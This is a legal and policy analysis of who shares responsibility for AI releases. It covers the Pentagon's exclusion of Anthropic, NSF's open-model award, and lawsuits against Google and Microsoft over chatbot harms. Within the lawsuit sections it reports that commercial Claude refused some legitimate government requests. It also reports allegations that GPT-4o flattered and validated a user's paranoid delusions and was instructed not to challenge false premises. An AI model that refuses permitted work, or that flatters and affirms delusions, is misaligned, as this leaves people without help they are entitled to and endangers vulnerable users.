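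For these reasons, a general duty to judge customers' releases seems like a bad idea. A narrower duty would be more workable. If a public authority had ordered a developer to withdraw a model, a chip seller could reasonably be required to refuse to sell the developer more chips to keep running it. The duty would apply only if the seller knew about the order and the purpose of the purchase, and the seller would not have to assess the model. The developer could still run the model on chips it already had.

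## Government money with conditions

Governments can attach conditions when they buy AI models or pay for the development of new ones. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its last restrictions on military use of Claude, and it excluded the company from its supply chain when Anthropic refused. At the time, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research, was paying a nonprofit to build models that anyone can download. Both conditions concern release decisions, the first about a model's safeguards for a particular customer and the second about who can get the model at all.

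### The contract and the two exceptions

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

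The military had its own version of the model, Claude Gov, with looser rules than those for commercial customers. For example, it could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement, and Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do.

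In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put the same term into every one of the department's contracts for AI services.

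Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential.

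Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

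### Reasons for the demand and for the refusal

The Pentagon's best argument was that a supplier should not have a say in military operations. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If the arrangement worked that way, a commander under attack might have to wait for an executive's permission. Hegseth called this a "veto power" over the military. Congress and the courts already decide what the military may lawfully do, and Anthropic was not elected to add to their rules.

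Michael also gave a much weaker reason in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

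Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Amodei wrote to Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be. He also thought AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

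Both sides therefore had decent reasons to part ways, since a buyer can want a product without the seller's restrictions and a seller can decline to provide one it considers unsafe for the purpose. The designation is much harder to defend because the department could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In July it said that its defence contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sound very similar to those it rejected from Anthropic. The two sets of terms may differ in who decides whether a use breaks the limit.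 In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. It won in California and lost in Washington.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the first law, Section 3252, was illegal. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond. She did not question the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers.

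The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

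The majority pointed to cases in which Claude had refused requests from government users. The California ruling describes one from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal in a commercial product is fairly weak evidence about Claude Gov, which the Pentagon tests before approving each new version for operations.

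The majority's reading of "manipulate" is also very broad. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the government could probably use the same reasoning against any of them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk designation. In October, 17 former national security officials similarly told the court that developers could not promise to make their products safe if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

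The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks broke down, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Lin relied on what officials had written at the time. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the company's risk had grown, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

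Both courts' accounts are probably partly right, but the appeals court's is more troubling for anyone who thinks developers can simply turn down a government's conditions. If Katsas is right, the government penalized Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and a company that refused quietly could expect the same treatment.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

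Until then, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work to other models. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

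Other parts of the government are still customers. Anthropic now offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a cybersecurity model, to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's cloud for the US government, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported.

Refusing was expensive, although the amount is uncertain. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of restrictions could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the department. It put the loss in 2026 at several billion dollars, at least ten times the ceiling of the contract. These were the company's own estimates, and the injunction prevented some of the damage. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares in November. A smaller developer that depended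 on defence customers might not have survived the same restrictions, and its managers would know that before they answered the Pentagon.

The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban than Hegseth had announced. They told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude for their other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, so the announcement had already hurt the company.

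### An award for fully open models

In August 2025, NSF announced an award to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, for a total of $152 million over five years. Nvidia's part includes computing systems built on its own chips. The project, called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, is meant to give American researchers models they can study and adapt for scientific work.

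The models must be "fully open". Ai2 uses this term for models whose training data and code it publishes along with the weights, so that other researchers can see how it made them and repeat the work. Most companies that release open-weight models don't publish their training data. The condition settles most of the release decision before the model exists, because the model will be public and nobody will be able to recall it.

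These models are below frontier scale. The largest model in Ai2's Olmo 3 family, from late 2025, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Kimi K2, a Chinese company's open-weight model from the same year, has about a trillion. A developer of Ai2's size can't match the computing budgets of OpenAI or Anthropic. The whole five-year award would have paid for less than four days of Anthropic's lease with SpaceX at the price they first agreed.

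The public descriptions of the award don't specify who decides when a model is ready, or whether Ai2 can withhold one on safety grounds. Ai2 builds and tests the models, so in practice it presumably decides the timing. Under the general rules for federal grants, a recipient needs the agency's approval to change the scope of a project, and can end an award by giving its reasons in writing. If tests showed a model was dangerous, Ai2 could probably ask NSF to let it keep the weights private, or give up the remaining money. But NSF would then have a say in the release, and it is unclear what standard it would apply.

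Ai2 was publishing fully open models well before the NSF award, so the condition probably changed little at first. It would matter more if Ai2 later wanted to hold back a model, because doing so could put a large part of its funding at risk.

### When the funder shares in the decision

A funder comes close to making a release decision jointly with the developer when its condition specifies the outcome, the developer would lose a lot by refusing, and the funder knows the risk. If a condition only requires a model to be useful for science, the developer still makes nearly all the choices. A developer that can easily do without the money can ignore the condition. A funder that could not have known of a danger is less to blame for it, unless it avoided finding out.

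The Pentagon's demand meets all three criteria fairly well. It required Anthropic to remove two specific safeguards, and Hegseth attached a severe penalty to refusal. Amodei had also explained in writing why he thought Claude was unsafe for those uses. If Anthropic had given in and Claude had then helped to kill the wrong people, the Pentagon could not have blamed the missing safeguard on Anthropic alone. It would also have been responsible as the user that chose to put Claude in the weapon.

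But Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon did not help bring about a release of Claude without those limits. The Pentagon is responsible for the pressure and the exclusion, and it may share responsibility for other developers' models if those developers removed safeguards to meet the same term. Three months after the designation, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 because officials thought its safeguards were too weak. Developers therefore could not assume that different departments wanted the same thing.

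NSF specified the outcome more completely than the Pentagon did, but it is harder to show that NSF put much pressure on Ai2 or knew of a particular danger. NSF can't know a model's capabilities before Ai2 trains it. The danger from models of the present size is probably small, so NSF bears little responsibility for their release. If Ai2 warned NSF about a much more capable model and NSF insisted on publication anyway, NSF would share responsibility for the release. Nvidia would too if it joined in that demand, regardless of any shares it held in other developers.

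### The developer may decline the money

The usual reply is that nobody has to take a government's money, which is a good argument against treating every grant condition as coercion. Ai2, for example, could have turned down the award and kept releasing models with other funding. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*).

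It works less well for Anthropic, which declined and then lost far more than the contract. Lin distinguished ending a contract, which a government does as a customer, from the measures against Anthropic, which she held were an exercise of sovereign power. No private customer could have ordered every military contractor to stop dealing with the company.

In 2013, the Supreme Court drew a similar line for grants in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*. The government had required groups that received HIV funding to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court allowed conditions that define what a funded programme does, but struck down this one because it controlled what the groups could say outside the programme. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (TPAF, 2026) argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the government had likewise imposed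 conditions that reached beyond the relevant contracts. By this reasoning, the Pentagon can insist on its own terms for Claude Gov, but can't use those terms to control Anthropic's other business.

A developer that is free to refuse a funder's conditions shares responsibility for accepting them, but that doesn't absolve the funder. If somebody pays a builder to leave out a fire exit, the builder should refuse, but the person who paid is also to blame for what happens in a fire. The developer's freedom to refuse is little evidence of how much responsibility the funder has.

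### The funder answers to voters

Governments can also reply that voters can remove them but can't remove Amodei or Hegseth's contractors. This is a strong reason to let elected officials, within the law, decide how the military fights. It is also a reason to be uneasy about a company writing its own rules for surveillance, even if those rules are good.

But voters can only judge what they know about. Much of the military's use of AI is classified, and few people read the terms of a research grant. The people most at risk from an autonomous weapon may live in another country and have no vote. Elections are also years apart and decided by many other issues, so they are a poor way to correct a decision about one safeguard. Congress could do better by passing laws that limit surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would leave the Pentagon and its suppliers with less to negotiate.

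### Immunity and the contractor defence

A person harmed by a government-funded model would find it hard to get compensation from the US government, which cannot be sued for damages without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many injuries caused by federal employees' negligence, but with large exceptions. One exception protects decisions that involve policy judgement, which would probably include choosing the terms of an AI contract or grant. Others cover wartime combat and injuries in foreign countries.

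The government is also not normally liable for mistakes by the organisations it funds. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), a child was hurt on an outing run by a community group that depended on federal money. The Supreme Court held that federal funding and detailed conditions did not make the group part of the government, because officials did not supervise its daily work. NSF would have a similar defence against a claim over a model that Ai2 built.

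Suppliers have a defence of their own. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash because he could not get out through the escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if three things are true:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not

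"All lawful uses" would probably not count as a precise specification, because it covers how the military may use a model, not how the developer must build it. A developer that accepted the term might therefore remain liable for a defect in the model. The defence would fit better if the Pentagon had told the developer to remove a particular safeguard and then approved the result. The victim might then be unable to recover damages from either, because the developer followed instructions and the government is immune.

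These rules limit who has to pay for harm, but they don't settle who helped cause it or who had a duty to prevent it. The Pentagon already tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations. Without creating a new right to sue, Congress could require the Pentagon to act on the results and to record its reasons when it overrides a developer's warning.

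## Lawsuits against Google and Microsoft as backers of chatbot makers

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have mostly sued the company that made it, but a few have also sued a larger company behind it. A mother in Florida sued Google over Character.AI, an app Google did not own, and the estate of a woman killed in Connecticut sued Microsoft over ChatGPT. Musk's case against OpenAI also included a claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its donors. Google settled, Musk lost because he sued too late, and the ChatGPT cases were still at an early stage in August 2026. The early rulings and the law behind them still show roughly what a claimant would have to prove.

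### Google's links to Character.AI

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life. He had spent much of the previous year talking to chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI, mostly ones that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. The federal court set out her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025).

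The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the chatbot model LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they wanted to release it publicly, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into what such a model wrote. According to Garcia, Google still encouraged the two engineers to stay and keep developing the technology, and they began working on their own company while still there. They left in November 2021 and launched Character.AI almost a year later.

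In May 2023, Google agreed to supply Character Technologies with cloud computing in exchange for a convertible note. In August 2024, under a $2.7 billion deal, Google got a licence to the company's language model and rehired both founders and several key employees. The licence was non-exclusive, but the defendants told the court that nobody else had one. Futurism noted that Shazeer, one of the founders, later helped lead work on Gemini, Google's own model.

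Garcia alleged that Character.AI's founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, and that they left a shell behind when they returned. A more innocent explanation is that the two engineers left because they were frustrated that Google wouldn't release their work, and Google later paid a lot to get them back. Google said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it had not created the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Internal emails might have shown which account was closer to the truth, but the case never reached trial.

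### Google as a component maker

Google asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the claims against it. At this stage an American court assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. A defendant that loses the motion has to hand over evidence and may face a trial, but the court has not found that it did anything wrong. On 21 May 2025, Conway let all of Garcia's claims continue except the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Law360 reported.

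Garcia's first theory was that Google was a component maker, meaning a firm that supplied part of a finished product that caused harm. Florida law makes such a firm liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, as when a truck crashes because its brakes fail. The firm is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and that combination was defective, even if the component itself was sound. For example, a brake maker might be liable if its engineers helped fit sound brakes to a truck that was too heavy for them.

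The theory requires a product. Conway accepted that Character.AI was one insofar as Garcia's claims concerned design choices, such as the lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations.

Conway also said that Google would not be a component maker merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that the model itself was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app. If that is true, the comparison with a brake maker is reasonable.

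Conway relied on the cloud deal to show that Google had taken part in building the model into the app. Garcia alleged that without Google's processors, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". This argument is much less convincing because, by the dates in the court's summary, Character.AI had been online for months and Sewell was already using it when the cloud partnership began in May 2023. Google's computers may have been essential to running the app by the time he died, but that doesn't mean Google took part in designing it, any more than an electricity supplier would have.

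However, Conway also cited a Florida case about a company that had designed car seats together with the car maker Saturn. The court found that this collaboration was not enough to count as substantial participation. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law on which Florida's rule draws, also says that giving technical advice about a component is not enough by itself.

Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure behind the app. The ruling seems less useful for suing an ordinary cloud company, because Garcia also made a claim about the model's origins at Google. Without it, Garcia would have had only the cloud deal. According to Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Google developed the technology, let it go and then partly brought it back. Few compute providers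 have a history like that with their customers, and Amazon and SpaceX, for example, did not develop Claude.

### Google as a knowing helper

Garcia's other theory was aiding and abetting. Under the rule Conway applied, a claimant has to show that another party did something wrong, that the defendant actually knew about it, and that the defendant substantially helped. It isn't enough that the defendant should have known, and routine business services don't count as substantial help.

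Garcia cited Google's internal research on LaMDA's dangers to users, which Conway thought could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. On whether Google had helped the company, Conway noted that Google's services were available only to highly sophisticated customers and that Google had tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

The evidence that Google knew of the app's risks looks thin, because Google had studied its own model, not the app that Character Technologies later built with its own training data and choices about age limits. Relying on this evidence also rewards companies that don't look for risks, since Google's research on LaMDA became the main evidence against the company. Google would have had little to gain by warning Character Technologies, whose founders had been at Google when it refused to release their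 model.

Conway was less careful about Google's role in her negligence analysis. She wrote that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI and were in a position to control that risk. But Character Technologies made the release decision, and the two sides disagreed about whether Google could control the risk.

Two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, asked the court to let Google appeal immediately. NetChoice (2025) objected that treating cloud services as "substantial assistance" created legal uncertainty, and argued in its summary of the brief that the law requires culpable, intentional participation in a wrong. The court refused permission to appeal in July 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), so no higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

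### The settlement

In January 2026, Google, Character Technologies and the founders agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case. Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants had also settled four other cases. The lawsuits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms, according to Dawn. The Florida court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

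The settlement is weak evidence about Google's responsibility. Google may have feared what a jury would decide, or may have wanted to avoid a painful public trial about a teenager's death. Without knowing the terms, outsiders can't tell whether Google itself paid anything. Conway's order remains one trial judge's view of facts that nobody had yet proved, and other courts don't have to follow it.

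### The Adams estate's claim against Microsoft

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for months about his belief that people were conspiring against him. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco that December. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* that it was the first wrongful death case over a chatbot to target Microsoft and the first to involve a homicide.

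The estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed Soelberg's delusions, for example by telling him that his mother's printer was a surveillance device. It blames GPT-4o, which OpenAI introduced in May 2024. According to the estate, OpenAI cut months of safety testing to a week to launch a day before Google, and Altman overrode the safety team's objections. The estate also alleges that OpenAI instructed the model not to challenge users' false premises.

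The estate alleges that Microsoft reviewed GPT-4o and signed off on it before its release "despite knowing safety testing had been truncated", according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*. The companies' joint safety board makes this at least plausible. But Microsoft described that board in 2023, before GPT-4o existed, so the description can't show what Microsoft reviewed in 2024 or knew about the tests.

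MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft face suit over woman's murder by ChatGPT-using son* (2025) lists claims including product liability and negligence, and the Daily Journal (2026) adds violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. The estate wants punitive damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to install safeguards, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025). None of the reported claims is for aiding and abetting, which probably helps the estate because negligence covers what Microsoft should have known as well as what it actually knew.

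The estate also sued 20 unnamed OpenAI employees and investors, which would allow it to add their names later. Its lead lawyer, Jay Edelson, also represents the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who took his own life. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* lists ten unnamed investors as defendants but doesn't include Microsoft. An investor that only provided money would be much harder to sue successfully than one that had approved the model.

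OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and did not address the merits of the allegations. Microsoft did not immediately comment. It will presumably deny that it had the final say over the launch. It could also argue that ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI and that knowing about a short test is different from knowing about a danger. Microsoft defended itself similarly against Musk, presenting itself as a responsible partner that knew of no wrongdoing.

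### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases about ChatGPT so that one judge could handle the questions they have in common. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which are about deaths. The court later added the Adams case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate has a separate case continuing in federal court over his death, not his mother's.

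By late July there were about two dozen lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) thought the litigation could take years. On 4 August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the cases for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). That decision did not determine whether Microsoft could be liable.

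The National Law Review noted that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. That argument could also help Microsoft, because if ChatGPT is a service, Microsoft's computers may not be a component of any product, and the plaintiffs would have to rely more on negligence.

The plaintiffs will also have to be specific about what Microsoft did. In June 2026, Kristie Carrier, a Canadian whose daughter had died, sued OpenAI and Altman. Her complaint describes OpenAI's operations as "powered by Microsoft Corporation" (Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026)). The same description fits much other software, and it doesn't connect Microsoft to the release of GPT-4o the way the Adams estate's allegation does.

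### Musk's claim that Microsoft helped to break a trust

Musk's case was about charitable donations rather than an injury. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, and he said he did so on the condition that it would be open source and stay a nonprofit. If so, OpenAI held the money in a charitable trust and could use it only for the agreed purpose. Musk argued that OpenAI broke the trust when it became a profit-making business, and that Microsoft aided and abetted the breach.

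Microsoft tried to have the aiding and abetting claim thrown out, but in January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let it proceed while dismissing Musk's claims that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself and interfered with a contract, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). She found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft had "actual knowledge beyond vague suspicion of wrongdoing", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), but she did not find that it had. The claim had to meet a higher standard than Garcia's did, because the two sides had already exchanged documents and questioned witnesses.

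At the trial, Microsoft's lawyers argued that nobody had ever told the company about Musk's conditions and that its own checks had not found them. Nadella testified that Musk had his phone number but never called to object. The lawyers also argued that Musk had waited too long to sue. They cited his 2020 post that OpenAI was essentially captured by Microsoft as evidence that he had known enough to sue years earlier, and one of them ended his closing argument by telling the jury to remember the post.

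In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Musk said he would appeal. In Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy pointed out that the arguments about timing overlapped with the arguments about whether Musk was right, and suggested that the jury had accepted both. But the jury's finding was only about timing, so it did not settle whether Microsoft knew of a breach or gave substantial help, or whether its approval rights amounted to control over OpenAI.

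One of Musk's two conditions, that OpenAI would be open source, concerned releases, and Microsoft's 2019 licence temporarily conflicted with it. If Musk had sued in time, a court might have had to decide whether a backer can be liable for using a contract to restrict a release. A ruling would have been useful, although it would have concerned harm to a donor's wishes rather than to anyone's safety.

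### Knowledge, help and intent

American courts took much of their approach to aiding and abetting from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a burglar killed a doctor who had surprised him. The burglar's partner, Linda Hamilton, was not there and did not know about the killing. But she had kept the books for his trade in stolen goods for years, and a federal appeals court held her liable for the death. The court considered what kind of act she had helped with, how much she helped and for how long, whether she was present, her relationship with the burglar, and her state of mind. Conway considered the same factors in Garcia's case.

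The Supreme Court narrowed this approach in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State, and relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under an anti-terrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms to recruit and raise money, but had done too little about it. All nine justices rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and nothing connected their services to the attack in particular.

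The court held that to be liable, a helper must take part in the wrong consciously, voluntarily and culpably. It weighed knowledge and help together, so a claimant with less evidence of one needs more evidence of the other. Someone who gives routine help and is indifferent to the result is much less likely to be liable than someone who wants the wrong to succeed.

The Supreme Court was even stricter in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for contributory infringement, copyright law's version of liability for helping. Cox had kept serving customers after receiving repeated notices that they were pirating music, and a jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the award but still held Cox liable for contributory infringement. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding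 that a provider is liable only if it intended customers to use its service for infringement. A claimant can show this intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law more than necessary.

Neither *Taamneh* nor *Cox* directly governs a claim like Garcia's or Adams's, because *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism law, *Cox* is about copyright, and state courts develop their own rules on injuries and deaths. But Conway relied on *Taamneh* to decide what counted as substantial help under Florida law, and other judges may well do the same. *Cox* would apply directly if, for example, musicians sued a cloud company because a developer had used the company's computers to copy their songs.

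### Ordinary compute rental

A company that only rents out computers would probably win under these tests. To be an aider and abettor, SpaceX, for example, would have to know about a particular wrong, such as Anthropic releasing a model with a serious fault that it had hidden from users. Knowing that AI can be dangerous would not be enough. Because SpaceX only rents computers to Anthropic, it has no obvious way of finding out about such a wrong.

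SpaceX has a weaker defence than Twitter had based on how much help it gave. Anyone can open a Twitter account, whereas Anthropic's lease is a negotiated contract for a large share of its computing power. Conway was right that such a service differs from one offered to the public. But she counted it against Google that it had tailored its service to Character Technologies' needs. Under *Cox*, the question would be whether the provider had tailored the service to the wrongdoing. A data centre designed for training large models suits a careful developer as well as a careless one. SpaceX would also earn the same rent if Claude never hurt anyone.

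A compute provider that kept running a model after a specific, credible warning of severe danger would share moral responsibility, as Amazon would have if Fable 5's weakness had been severe. But Cox kept supplying customers after specific notices and still won its case. A provider that stays silent and keeps charging for compute could behave badly and still owe the victims nothing, unless state courts take a broader view or legislators create a separate duty. A company like Amazon that also sells the model is at greater legal risk, because a claimant might be able to sue it as a seller without proving that it helped someone else cause the harm.

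### Signing off on a release

The alleged sign-off is a stronger basis for a claim than supplying OpenAI with the same service as other customers, because it was a decision about one model. If the allegation is true, Microsoft looked at GPT-4o, learned that the testing had been short, and agreed to the launch anyway. If its agreement was necessary, Microsoft could also have stopped or delayed that release without cutting off OpenAI's access to its computers.

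Companies have been sued for approving products they neither made nor sold. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in a pair of shoes she had bought in reliance on *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligence in endorsing them, though not under the stricter rules that apply to manufacturers. Adams never used ChatGPT and could not have relied on Microsoft's approval, so her estate would need a different argument. American courts can also hold a company liable to third parties if it takes on a safety check for someone else and increases the danger by doing it carelessly. That rule fits the estate's allegations better, provided that Microsoft's review was meant to protect the public and not only Microsoft's own products.

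The estate would still have a lot to prove. If Microsoft could only comment on the model, OpenAI might have launched it on the same day anyway. Causation would be harder to prove, because Soelberg's conversations took place in 2025, and OpenAI had changed GPT-4o by then. In April of that year it withdrew one update within days because the model had become too flattering. Microsoft might say that it approved a different version, and that a few more weeks of testing in 2024 would not have revealed what happens when a delusional man talks to a chatbot for months. The estate's best reply is the alleged instruction not to challenge false premises, because a careful reviewer could have noticed it without long tests.

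A verdict against Microsoft might also lead backers to stop reviewing their partners' models. Negligence law reduces this risk a little, because a reviewer that takes reasonable care is not liable for what it misses. But a company in Microsoft's position could still protect itself most easily by withdrawing from the safety review, since it would keep its licence, shares and revenue.

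## How law tests for influence without control

A claim for aiding and abetting depends on what a backer knew and how much it helped. In other areas of law, the first question is how much influence one organisation has over another that it does not formally control. Competition authorities assess this to decide whether a deal counts as a merger, and courts have assessed it to decide who pays to clean up polluted land and who must protect people's personal data. These rules were not written for AI releases, but the UK's competition authority has already applied its merger rules to Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

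### Three levels of control in UK merger law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it brings two businesses under common ownership or control, and a company can have "control" with much less than a majority stake. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes three levels of control.

| Level | What the acquirer can do | Typical evidence |
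|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the other company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals | Enough votes to block important resolutions, a board seat, or the other company's dependence on it for supplies or money |
| De facto control | Determine the other company's policy | The same kinds of evidence, strong enough to show that the acquirer gets its way in practice |
| Controlling interest | Decide as a matter of law | A majority of the votes |

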